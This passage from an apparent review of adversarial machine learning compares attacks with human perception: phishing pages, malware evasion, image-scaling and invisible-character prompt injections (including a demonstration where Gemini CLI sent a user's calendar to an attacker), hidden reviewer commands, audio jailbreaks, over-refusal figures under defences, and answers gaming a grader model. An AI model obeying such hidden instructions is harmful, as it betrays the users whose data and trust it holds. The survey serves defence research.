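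Researchers had often shown that altered phishing pages can pass a filter, but rarely checked whether those pages still fool people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested altered pages on both a filter and people. Their filter examined a page's HTML, the code that describes its content and layout. It caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones. They altered phishing pages in four ways and kept examples that the filter missed. They also used phishing pages made by criminals that had passed a commercial filter.

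Two groups of 235 people took part, and each person rated 15 screenshots, which gave 7,050 responses. Everyone saw seven genuine pages. The first group also saw eight ordinary phishing pages, while the second saw eight adversarial ones, half from the laboratory and half from criminals.

| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Adversarial, all types | 62% |
| Laboratory, added typos | 85% |
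| Laboratory, other three changes | 50–56% |
| Criminals' pages that passed a commercial filter | 63% |

None of the other three laboratory changes (small images at the bottom of the page, a visible password and a new background) made a statistically detectable difference. A new background alters far more pixels than a typo, but only 3 of the 89 explanations analysed for those pages mentioned it. People who rated a page as phishing most often cited its text as the reason. A pixel norm would therefore rank these changes in almost the reverse order of how much they matter to a reader.

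The participants knew that they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than somebody who follows a link in a hurry, but they saw no web addresses and couldn't click on anything. The task can be hard even with more information. In *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers had up to two minutes with each of 60 scam websites of various kinds. They correctly identified 37, mistook ten for genuine sites and couldn't decide about the other 13.

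### Passing the filter and fooling the reader

A phishing page needs both steps to work, so

success rate = probability of passing the filter × probability that a page which passed fools the reader.

In Yuan's study, an ordinary phishing page passes the filter 2% of the time and fools 49% of readers, so it succeeds about 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098). An adversarial page fools only 38% of readers, but it succeeds more often than an ordinary page if it passes the filter more than 2.6% of the time (0.0098 / 0.38). Even a page with typos, which fools 15% of readers, needs to pass only about 6.5% of the time to match the ordinary page.

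This calculation assumes that ordinary pages which slip past the filter fool people as often as ordinary pages in general. The researchers didn't select the ordinary pages by whether they passed, so the filter would probably have caught most of the ones people rated. The study also can't show how often altering a page gets it past the filter, because it included only altered pages that had passed.

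The result depends a lot on how good the filter is. With these reader figures, an altered page has to pass the filter about 1.3 times as often as an ordinary one (0.49 / 0.38). That is easy when ordinary pages pass 2% of the time, but deployed filters seem to miss far more. In October 2026, Kaur and colleagues searched newly certified web domains for scams and found 934 sites that tried to steal login details. At the first check, Google Safe Browsing, which protects Chrome, Safari and Firefox, flagged 44.1% of them, and Microsoft's SmartScreen flagged 41.6%. In total, 61.2% were flagged by at least one of four tools.

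If ordinary pages pass Safe Browsing 55.9% of the time and fool 49% of readers, they already succeed about 27% of the time. An altered page would have to pass 72% of the time to do better. Even if it always passed, its success rate would be only 1.4 times that of the ordinary page, compared with 39 times under the laboratory filter. (This combines figures from different pages, so it is only a rough guide.)

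Filters also block more pages over time. In the week after the researchers reported all the scam sites they had found, including those that didn't steal logins, Safe Browsing's coverage rose from 16.3% to 33.0%. Altering a page may therefore be useful partly because it delays blocking.

Criminals often evade detection without computing any perturbation. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 451,000 real phishing pages to test detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands. Most did notably worse than their designers had reported. One caught 78% of phishing pages but also flagged 93% of genuine ones. The attackers' tricks included removing the logo and writing "FACEBOOK" in capitals.

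### Pages that hide from the filter

An attacker can also leave the page unchanged and control who sees it. Many phishers use a kit, a ready-made package of files for running a fake site. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) describes 600 kits that block listed internet addresses and 439 that check which browser a visitor claims to use. The blocked addresses include those of research institutions that scan the web. A scanner at one of these addresses never receives the page that the victim sees.

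This probably works better for the attacker than altering the page, because it raises the chance of passing the filter without making the page any less convincing. In a two-week pilot reported in *TraceScope* (2026), 18 of 71 links were in dispute because the sites worked for people but blocked automated scrapers. Even a filter that correctly classified every page it received would have missed the pages that blocked its scraper.

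Defenders can study evidence outside a phishing page or interact with the page as a victim would. *PhishLumos* (2025) analyses the infrastructure behind a page because automated tools often fail to retrieve the page itself. Kaur and colleagues' program instead opens a site in a browser, clicks on page elements, fills in forms with invented details and searches the web to check the site's claims. On one fake prize giveaway, it found that the countdown restarted after reaching zero and that the "free" backpack required a credit card.

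The researchers' program flagged 4,054 of about 553,000 live sites, and they confirmed 4,042 as scams. They also checked 2,000 of the sites it had passed and found one scam, which would suggest a few hundred misses overall, though an estimate based on one case is very uncertain. The program took a median of 44 seconds to investigate a test site, which is fast enough to find scams in advance but much too slow for a browser to check a page before displaying it.

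### Malware has to keep working

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on attacks that have to produce a real object, such as a working program:

- *Available changes*: what the attacker can do to the object. They may be able to add code safely, for example, but not remove any.
- *Preserved function*: the altered program must still do what the attacker wants. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests.
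- *Survival of preprocessing*: the changes must withstand routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.
- *Plausibility*: the program must look genuine to a person who inspects it.

None of these requires the altered file to be close to the original. In image research, a norm bound helps ensure that the correct label stays the same. For malware, testing whether the program still works does this directly. The size of the change would be a bad substitute, because one wrong instruction can stop a program from running, while a megabyte of unused code may have no effect on what it does. Malware therefore fits Gilmer's content-constrained rule set, with the harmful code as the payload.

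The victim has no original to compare with either. If the defender has one, staying close to it hurts the attacker, because antivirus products keep signatures of known malicious files.

Malware attackers also have less control over a detector's input than someone who can set each pixel of an image. The detector Drebin records which permissions, web addresses and other components an Android app contains, then adds up a weight for each. Suppose a malicious app scores 3 and any score above 0 raises an alarm. The attacker adds a component worth −4, but the supporting code it needs adds 0.5. The app still passes, but its score is −0.5 instead of the intended −1. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended additions side-effect features.

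Their attack added code from harmless apps and arranged for it never to run. It fooled both Drebin and a hardened version on every app that the researchers' software tools could process. Both detectors examined files without running them. The hardened version forced the attacker to change more features, which would count as greater robustness under a norm, but the attack still usually took less than two minutes per app. The researchers therefore conclude that norms overestimate the protection.

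### Apps that install but don't work

Pierazzi and colleagues checked that their altered apps would install and start on a simulated phone. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *DroidBreaker* by running the original and altered apps on a real phone and comparing the system functions each one called.

Pierazzi's published code produced only 4 of 100 apps in a test against Drebin, and none of the four ran. After two repairs to the code, all 50 apps in the runtime test ran, but only 32 behaved like the originals (the paper's text gives 38). Some failures came from conflicts between software versions, so the attack may have worked better on the systems of its time.

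Counting broken apps as successes can greatly inflate an attack's success rate. AdvDroidZero fooled the Drebin detector 84% of the time, but only about 48% after Scano and colleagues allowed for apps that no longer worked. The same correction lowered the rate for their own attack from 94% to 86%. They estimated both lower figures by multiplying the evasion rate by the share of working apps in a sample of 50. This assumes that apps that evade the detector are no more likely to break than others.

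Their attack on Drebin and its hardened version changed about 9 components per app on average, compared with 914 for the repaired version of Pierazzi's attack. Small changes help the attacker here because they carry less risk of breaking something, even though nobody measures the distance from the original.

### Commercial scanners and human analysts

Scano and colleagues also uploaded their apps to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Signing the original apps with a new certificate reduced the figure to 22%, so about a third of the drop required no change to the apps' code.

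An average over 70 antivirus engines doesn't show whether an attack would get past the one product on a victim's device. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), most of the top ten antivirus products resisted the paper's altered files fairly well, while some other engines on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable.

The two groups of Android researchers disagree about whether malware has to look plausible to an analyst. Pierazzi and colleagues want attacks to be inconspicuous, partly because antivirus companies often treat disguised code as suspicious in itself. Scano and colleagues reply that fooling a detector and fooling an analyst are different goals, and that nobody has tested whether the supposedly plausible apps look genuine to analysts.

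Scano and colleagues seem right in the case of malware that no one examines before it runs. An analyst who studies it a week later can shorten the attack but can't undo the first infections. Plausibility matters more if a person reviews each app before publication. Suspicion of disguised code is also a reason for caution, but an automatic check can act on it without an analyst.

### Watching the program run

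Antivirus products usually work in stages. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical sequence. The product first compares a file with blocklists and signatures, then applies models that inspect the file without running it. If these checks are inconclusive and the user opens the file, a behavioural detector watches what the program does, such as which files it accesses and which other programs it starts.

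Behavioural detection should be a strong control against the Android attacks above. Code that never runs doesn't change a program's behaviour, and attacks score better on Scano's test when they leave that behaviour unchanged. An attacker who preserves the program's function therefore gives a behavioural detector much the same evidence as before.

Behavioural detectors do much worse in practice than in the laboratory. Researchers usually train and test them on recordings from a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs. Kaya and colleagues tested them on recordings from real users' computers, where the malware had already got past a vendor's defences. The table shows how much malware the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

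| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | about 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% |

One reason is that the earlier stages remove the easy cases. When the sandbox test was adjusted for this, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. If the earlier stages stop 900 of 1,000 malicious programs, a behavioural detector that catches 95% of the remaining 100 misses five, while one that catches 49% misses 51.

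Another reason is that malware, like a phishing kit, can behave differently when it detects an automatic observer. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes, often by stopping early. Models trained on sandbox recordings therefore learn to treat a very short recording as a sign of malware, which it isn't on real computers. Better training methods raised the two lower figures in the table only to 22% and 52%.

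Even a correct alarm at this stage comes after the program has started. The product can quarantine the program and delete its files, but it can't retrieve a password the program has already sent.

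## Images and text that look different to people and to models

A phishing kit can send one page to a scanner and another to the victim. An attacker can get a similar effect from a single file if a person sees one version of it and the model receives another. This can happen with large pictures, because many systems shrink them before the model processes them. It can also happen with text, which a person sees as shapes on a screen but a model receives as character codes.

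People may be unable to notice these attacks, but a fairly simple program can usually detect them, as one line of code did with edited spectrograms.

### How shrinking changes a picture

Many image classifiers accept only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the surrounding software reduces larger pictures first. The simplest method keeps a regular grid of pixels and discards the rest. Take a picture of four by four pixels, where 0.9 is light and 0.1 is dark:

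```
0.1  0.9  0.9  0.9
0.9  0.9  0.9  0.9
0.9  0.9  0.1  0.9
0.9  0.9  0.9  0.9
```

Suppose the software keeps only the first and third pixels of the first and third rows:

```
0.1  0.9
0.9  0.1
```

A light picture with two dark specks is now half dark. The twelve discarded pixels could have had any values without affecting the result. If the software had averaged each block of four pixels instead, the two dark values would have become 0.7, and the small copy would have looked light, like the original.

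In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the problem to this unequal treatment of pixels. If a method calculates each new pixel from a window σ pixels wide and shrinks the picture by a factor of β in each direction, at most σ²/β² of the original pixels affect the result. When a picture shrinks fivefold in each direction, a method that copies single pixels uses at most 4% of them, and one with a window two pixels wide uses at most 16%. Attackers can reduce this share by submitting a larger picture.

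### A wolf inside a sheep

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a picture that looks like a sheep at full size and a wolf when shrunk. Baidu's image service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a confidence of 0.94. The researchers then hid a sheep in 935 pictures of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or goat, while Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. None of the services revealed how it shrank pictures, but 150 test images could cover the few plausible settings.

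Resisting every small perturbation would not help a classifier here, because it receives an ordinary picture of a wolf and labels it correctly, although the person who uploaded the picture saw a sheep.

Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people and asked which subjects they saw, with the visible subject, the hidden one and an unrelated one as options. With the libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow, people missed most of the attacks once the picture shrank more than fivefold. With two methods from a third library, Pillow, they always spotted the hidden subject. Pillow widens its window of pixels as the picture shrinks, so the attacker has to change many more pixels. People counted as fooled if they named only the visible subject, even if they had noticed odd specks, so the results may understate how many would have become suspicious.

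### The calendar demonstration

By 2025, some AI products could read text in a picture and act on it, so an attacker could hide instructions in an image. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a Google tool operated by typed commands. The shrunken copy of the picture contained readable instructions. The tool followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

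Gemini CLI did not show users the copy of the picture that the model received. Vertex AI Studio, another Google product, displayed the full-size picture, which is arguably worse because it suggests that the model receives the same one. The security firm also reports successful attacks on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. It gives no success rates, so its report does not establish how often the attack works.

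The calendar theft also worked because Gemini CLI's connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, approved every action by default without asking the user. If the tool had asked for confirmation, the user could have questioned why it was sending an email in response to a picture.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that nothing needs shrinking. If a system has to shrink pictures, it should show the user exactly what the model receives, even in command-line tools. A preview should work much better against this attack than against an ordinary perturbation, because the hidden instruction is in plain words, while a perturbation usually means nothing to a person. But nobody may be looking at the preview when an agent browses the web alone. The firm considers it more important that text in a picture can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

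Of the four companies in the 2019 study, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem to the researchers and were working on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing solutions. The 2025 post records no reply from Google or Genspark, and neither does SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*. The firm's follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe (2025) extended the idea to other conversions, including audio conversions.

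### Comparing the large and small versions

Here the defender has both the uploaded picture and the reduced copy, so a program can check whether they match. Someone inspecting an ordinary adversarial example usually has no original to compare it with.

Xiao and colleagues tried a simple check that compares how many pixels have each level of brightness before and after shrinking. In the four-by-four example, the share of dark pixels rises from one-eighth to one-half. The similarity between the two counts, where 1 means identical proportions, was 0.96 for an unaltered picture of a sheep and 0.50 for the picture with the hidden wolf.

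A short line of hidden text might change these counts much less than a hidden wolf does. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report more capable checks in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. Their checks reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole picture, even when the attacker adapted to the checks, and also did well when only a small part of the picture changed.

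*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that uses an image generator to blend text into busy textures such as foliage or woven cloth. The researchers showed 300 pictures to four commercial models at 512 by 512 pixels and again after shrinking them. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the text only in the smaller version.

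| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The highest figure comes from an image size that the paper describes as a stress test, far smaller than the 224 by 224 pixels that even older classifiers use. The test also compares two answers from a model, so it doesn't establish that people would miss the text, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim they would.

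When two web agents encountered these pictures, they took actions relevant to the attacker's goal in 4.0% and 3.7% of cases, compared with 2.3% and 1.7% for baseline images. With 300 cases each, those differences are only five and six cases, which could easily be chance.

Averaging blocks of pixels helps against the attack in the four-by-four example, but it only reduced this attack's success rate from 68% to 67%, presumably because the lettering is spread over many pixels. Zhao and colleagues got better results with a program that checks nine reduced copies of each picture for text and rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the copies but not in the full-size version. This cut successful attacks from 43 of 70 to 17 of 70, and from 17 of 40 to 6 of 40 after the attacker adapted once.

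The program rejected no clean pictures in these tests, but with samples of only 70 and 40, a false positive rate of 2% or 3% could easily go unnoticed. It also has to process ten versions of every picture.

### Characters that look the same

Computers store each character as a number. In Unicode, a standard that covers most of the world's writing systems, the word "bank" is the list (98, 97, 110, 107). If someone replaces the "a" with a Cyrillic letter of the same shape, the list becomes (98, 1072, 110, 107). If they insert an invisible character instead, it becomes (98, 97, 8203, 110, 107). All three versions normally look the same on a screen, but they are different inputs to a model.

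In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied both tricks and two others, which use control characters to reorder or delete text on the screen. They allowed up to five changes per sentence. Look-alikes, reordering and deletion each reduced the performance of an IBM toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because its software discarded them.

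In another task, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer up to 80% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when the text was unchanged. The attacks also worked on translation services from Google and Microsoft.

A limit on the number of changes would be a poor guide to what a reader notices, because a thousand invisible characters look the same as one. But a program can find them in a single pass by checking each character's code against a list. These attacks are therefore covert, in the sense used for the bank's phone service, but they stop being surreptitious once somebody adds that scan. Boucher and colleagues offer a free detector on their website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*.

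The tricks still work on some systems. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that messages with invisible or look-alike characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models recognise many look-alikes and substitute the usual character, but miss others, including one version of the digit 7.

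### Instructions hidden in documents

Unicode also has invisible counterparts to the English letters, so an attacker can write a whole sentence that people can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions containing hidden instructions to give a particular wrong answer. The instructions used either these characters or a code made of two other invisible ones.

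The models followed at most 1.1% of the hidden instructions when they had no tools and no hint about the code. When they could run programs but had no hint, they followed between 0% and 11%. When they could run programs and had an explanation of the code, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%. The highest figures mostly measure whether a model can decode a message when told how. An attacker who controls only a web page or document can't add the explanation to the system's instructions, so the low figures apply better to that attacker.

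*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes that teachers put invisible characters in assignment texts to catch students who paste the assignment into a chatbot and hand in its answer.

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their manuscripts by setting ordinary letters in white or in tiny type, so that human reviewers would miss them. In July 2025, 18 manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, contained hidden commands such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW ONLY", according to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). The commands were aimed at reviewers who let a language model write the review. Elsevier forbids reviewers to use AI, while Springer Nature allows limited use if they disclose it.

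It's unclear whether the commands worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one that also asked the model not to mention any negatives, but the model mentioned some anyway. It gave the paper a high rating both with and without the command.

A scan of character codes would not find white text, because the letters are normal. A program can instead check the colour and size of the type, or compare the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI-assisted reviewing, proposes a similar check that compares two independent extractions of a document's text. For both pictures and documents, a filter that reads prompts for suspicious instructions can help only if it receives the same version of the input as the model.

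### Why the checks were missing

Xiao and colleagues point out that the designers of scaling software assumed pictures came from cameras and other natural sources, so the designers had no reason to plan for pixels chosen by an attacker. They may also have faced little pressure to change the software. Xiao and colleagues warned in 2019 that the attack could be used to tamper with training data, but had no evidence that anyone was doing so.

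Designers of text systems have less excuse than designers of image systems for not knowing about such attacks. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts that in 2018, criminals put invisible characters in web links to get phishing emails past Microsoft's filters for Office 365. Spammers had used such tricks too, yet Boucher and colleagues found that the designers of many language systems seemed to have ignored them completely.

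Part of the explanation may be how researchers test models. They usually start with the input the model receives, after any shrinking or text extraction, so their results miss any difference between that input and what a user sees on screen.

A shrinking method that uses every pixel takes longer and can blur details that a classifier needs. Quiring and colleagues also proposed replacing the pixels that influence the shrunken image with values typical of their neighbours. This preserves more detail, but the computation required grows with the square of the shrinking factor.

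### The cost for other languages

Deleting every invisible character would do little harm to most English text, but other languages need some of them. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that one keeps letters from joining and another helps display languages written from right to left. Graves warns that crudely deleting invisible characters would also break Indic scripts and emoji made of several symbols joined by an invisible character.

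Persian writers, for example, use an invisible character in many common words. Suppose a service receives 950,000 English messages and 50,000 Persian ones a day, all of them genuine, and rejects any that contain such a character. If 0.1% of the English messages and 30% of the Persian ones contain one, the service rejects 950 English messages and 15,000 Persian ones. The overall false positive rate is only 1.6%, but about 94% of the rejected messages are in Persian.

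Look-alikes are harder to handle because each one is a normal letter in some language. A program that changed every Cyrillic "а" to the Latin one would damage ordinary Russian just as the attack damages English. A narrower rule could flag only words that mix alphabets. It would miss words made entirely of look-alikes, and it would flag harmless text that adds a Russian ending to a foreign brand name.

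Boucher and colleagues also tested a check that draws the text as an image, reads the image with text recognition software and passes the result to the model, so it doesn't depend on lists of characters. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. But it lowered the quality score of ordinary translations by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread clean text.

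Graves recommends filtering only the patterns that attackers use to encode messages. This would leave most Persian and Hindi text unaffected, but it would miss an attacker who inserts a single invisible character to split a word that a spam filter checks for.

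## Language models that take spoken or written requests

Papers on language models often treat instructions hidden in documents and requests typed into a chatbot as one problem, although they involve different observers. An attacker who hides an instruction in a document expects someone else to open it, but a person typing a request into a chatbot has nobody to hide it from.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the developer trained the model not to give, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by putting instructions into something the user gives the model, such as an email or a recording of a meeting, and the model follows them.

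In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) saw little value in making attacks on language models invisible, because no human checks the inputs. They proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget instead of the size of the change to the input. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, but an injection may have to go unnoticed by a user who hears or reads the input.

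In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between jailbreaking and injection attacks that use audio. A jailbreaker controls everything the model receives, while an injector controls only the recording, can't know what the user will ask, and has to act while the user is present. The user need not be present in one of the paper's own scenarios, because some agents fetch audio from web pages or messages by themselves. If nobody plays the recording, the injector, like a jailbreaker, doesn't need to fool a listener.

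### Spoken jailbreaks

Older voice systems transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model, so a text filter can check the transcript. Newer audio-language models process the sound directly, which preserves tone and emphasis but leaves no transcript to check unless the service makes one separately.

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models of this kind on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all in synthetic speech. They compared two defences, a filter that checks the sound before the model receives it and a warning in the model's instructions. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer, and its last row shows how often they refused harmless requests.

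| Request | No defence | Sound filter | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, spoken plainly | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Set in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Mixed with harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 sound effects | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless, refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

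The filter caught nearly all the explicit jailbreaks. With the filter on, an attacker would have had more success asking plainly than using one of them. The filter hardly helped against an attacker who tried 20 ways of speaking. The warning worked better than the filter against most of the attacks, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests.

The paper's overall success rate of 24.5% without a defence includes the plain requests. Excluding these, the average across the five attacks is 28.0% without a defence, 19.0% with the filter and 7.7% with the warning.

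Feng and colleagues also measured delay. Preparing, answering and scoring a plain request took 3.3 seconds, compared with 11.9 for a story and 74.8 for trying 20 ways of speaking. They conclude that stories are the more practical threat, but a jailbreaker alone at a computer can easily wait 75 seconds. A bigger drawback for the attacker is that up to 20 versions of one forbidden request would appear in the account's history. The test didn't include monitoring of that history. The defender's filter added only 0.14 seconds.

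The researchers say they did not measure stealth, including how natural the speech sounds. In a jailbreak, the only person who hears the clip is the person who made it, so stealth matters only if an automatic check responds to it.

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, did not try to make their attacks inconspicuous. They had a speech generator read jailbreak texts in five styles, such as commanding or soothing. On one set of requests, the best style succeeded against GPT-4o Realtime 66.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the same texts in writing. Against the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, success fell from 76.7% in writing to 70.3% in speech. A bystander might well find a soothing request for dangerous instructions strange, but an attacker can carry out a jailbreak with no one else present.

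For the same reason, it makes sense that some audio jailbreaks are designed without regard to human hearing. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines one that limits only the largest change to the waveform, without the masking calculations that earlier attacks used to make their changes hard to hear.

### Injections while the user listens

Chen and Wang's group altered 15-second recordings so that a model would follow the attacker's instruction whatever the user asked. Across 13 models, the attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. The types included refusing to help, passing on a malicious link and sending an email the user hadn't requested.

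The attack makes its changes resemble an echo. The researchers calculated how closely the result matched a reference recording, using four measures:

- *Signal-to-noise ratio* averaged 28.6 to 30.1 decibels, so the perturbation had roughly a thousandth of the recording's energy. As Ettenhofer's listening test showed, a better ratio doesn't always mean a less noticeable change.
- *Mel-cepstral distance* compares the frequency patterns of two sounds on a scale based on human hearing. It averaged 2.4 to 4.2, where lower means more similar. It is closer to what people hear, but still depends on a comparison that the user can't make.
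- *Estimated speech quality* was 3.16 on a scale that ends at about 4.5.
- *Estimated intelligibility* was 0.92 out of 1. This predicts whether a listener would understand the words, which they could do while noticing that something was wrong.

The reference was a copy of the original with a natural echo added, so the scores leave out the effect of the echo itself. That is partly fair, because the user never hears the original and many real recordings have an echo. But an echo that seems normal in a recorded meeting might seem odd in a studio recording, and none of the four measures distinguishes these cases.

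The user can also observe what the model does. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model read the user's calendar and email the contents. The attack succeeded 95% and 83% of the time on two models, but only 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The attacks also transferred to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, causing the agents to misuse their tools in 41% to 65% of trials. The researchers tested only clips that had already worked on a local model, so the success rate over all clips would be somewhat lower.

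Chen, Wang and colleagues tested an automatic check in which the model compared its answer with the user's request. The check caught only 28% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 4%. It almost never caught attacks that merely made the model refuse, since a refusal looks like an ordinary answer. Four of *WaveGuard*'s alterations, adapted to these models, were little better than chance at detecting attacks.

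A detector that examined the model's attention, meaning how strongly each part of the input influences the answer, caught 93% of attacks. After the attacker adapted, the detector caught 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

### Recognising the words

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes WhisperInject, an attack that alters a recording of a harmless question, such as "How's the weather today?", so that the model gives a harmful answer. Its average success rate across five models ranged from 46% to 81%, depending on the set of harmful requests and the method of judging the answers. Five listeners who did not know the phrases in advance each correctly identified the spoken words in all 66 altered clips.

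This is strong evidence that people can understand the words, although the clips used only two phrases, so listeners who recognised a phrase once could easily recognise it again. It doesn't show that the clips sound normal. The paper claims only that the words are recognisable, and acknowledges that the clips may be noticeably distorted.

The distortion is probably considerable. The attack could change each measurement by up to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is full volume. That is about 6,550 in 16-bit units, 13 times the change that *WaveGuard* calls fairly perceptible. The listeners made no mistakes even though estimated intelligibility was about 0.70, which suggests that people can understand badly distorted speech. Asking them a question such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" might have produced a very different result, as it did in the tests of attacks on voice assistants.

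It's also unclear which observer the harmless words are meant to fool. A jailbreaker has no listener to deceive. A victim who asked about the weather and received instructions for a crime would notice the answer, even if the recording sounded perfect. The wording would be most useful against a filter that checks only a transcript, but the researchers didn't run the clips through a separate speech recogniser, so they don't know what transcript such a filter would receive.

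A filter on the answers would probably stop many of these attacks. One of the paper's three judges was LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, which rated 75% of the answers unsafe on one set of requests and 81% on the other. A service that used LlamaGuard as a filter would have blocked all of those answers, but any harmful answers it missed would still have got through.

### Perplexity

Some of the earliest automatic checks for typed jailbreaks looked for text that nobody would normally write. In 2023, researchers published a program that finds strings that make a model answer a forbidden request when they are added to it. The strings looked like gibberish. This didn't matter to the attacker, who had no reader to fool, but it made the prompts easy for a program to flag.

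The usual measure is perplexity, which describes how unlikely a text is under a language model. The model reads the text token by token and assigns each token a probability based on those before it. For *t* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × sum of log *p*(token | earlier tokens)).

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a fourth token has a probability of 1/10,000, perplexity rises to about 28. But in a prompt of 100 tokens, one such token raises perplexity only from 4 to about 4.3. Some filters therefore check short stretches of the prompt, called windows, as well as the whole prompt.

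For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 attack prompts with the published program and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, particularly short ones containing code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or words from other languages.

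The attacks were usually longer than odd but harmless prompts, so the researchers trained a classifier on both length and perplexity. It caught 355 of the 359 optimised attacks in the test set but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, because they used ordinary sentences.

Jain and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their filters caught almost every optimised prompt, but also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions when checking the whole prompt and 8.9% when checking it in windows. The researchers considered this too many to refuse outright, and suggested using the flags to trigger other defences or help identify malicious users.

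The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the filter and tried to keep perplexity low. These attackers could usually pass the whole-prompt check, but the best attack passed the window check only 32% of the time. The researchers attributed the low pass rate to the search programs available in 2023, which struggled to make text both natural and effective.

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) report that newer, fluent attacks can have the same whole-prompt perplexity as normal text. Their detector instead checks whether the model's uncertainty about the next token keeps rising through the prompt, so an isolated odd word doesn't trigger it.

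Perplexity has the same weakness against injections. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter for emails that the model retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. A user who opened the email would presumably notice the gibberish too, so the filter is most useful when nobody reads the email.

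*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied answers written to get undeserved high marks from a language model that grades them. It checked the answers with a perplexity filter and with 16 people who knew about the possible attacks. The people flagged at least 95% of answers with stock phrases added and 49% of those that were just longer than necessary. They flagged 14% of answers from the paper's own attack, close to the 12% of unaltered answers they flagged by mistake.

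### Natural wording as a limit on attacks

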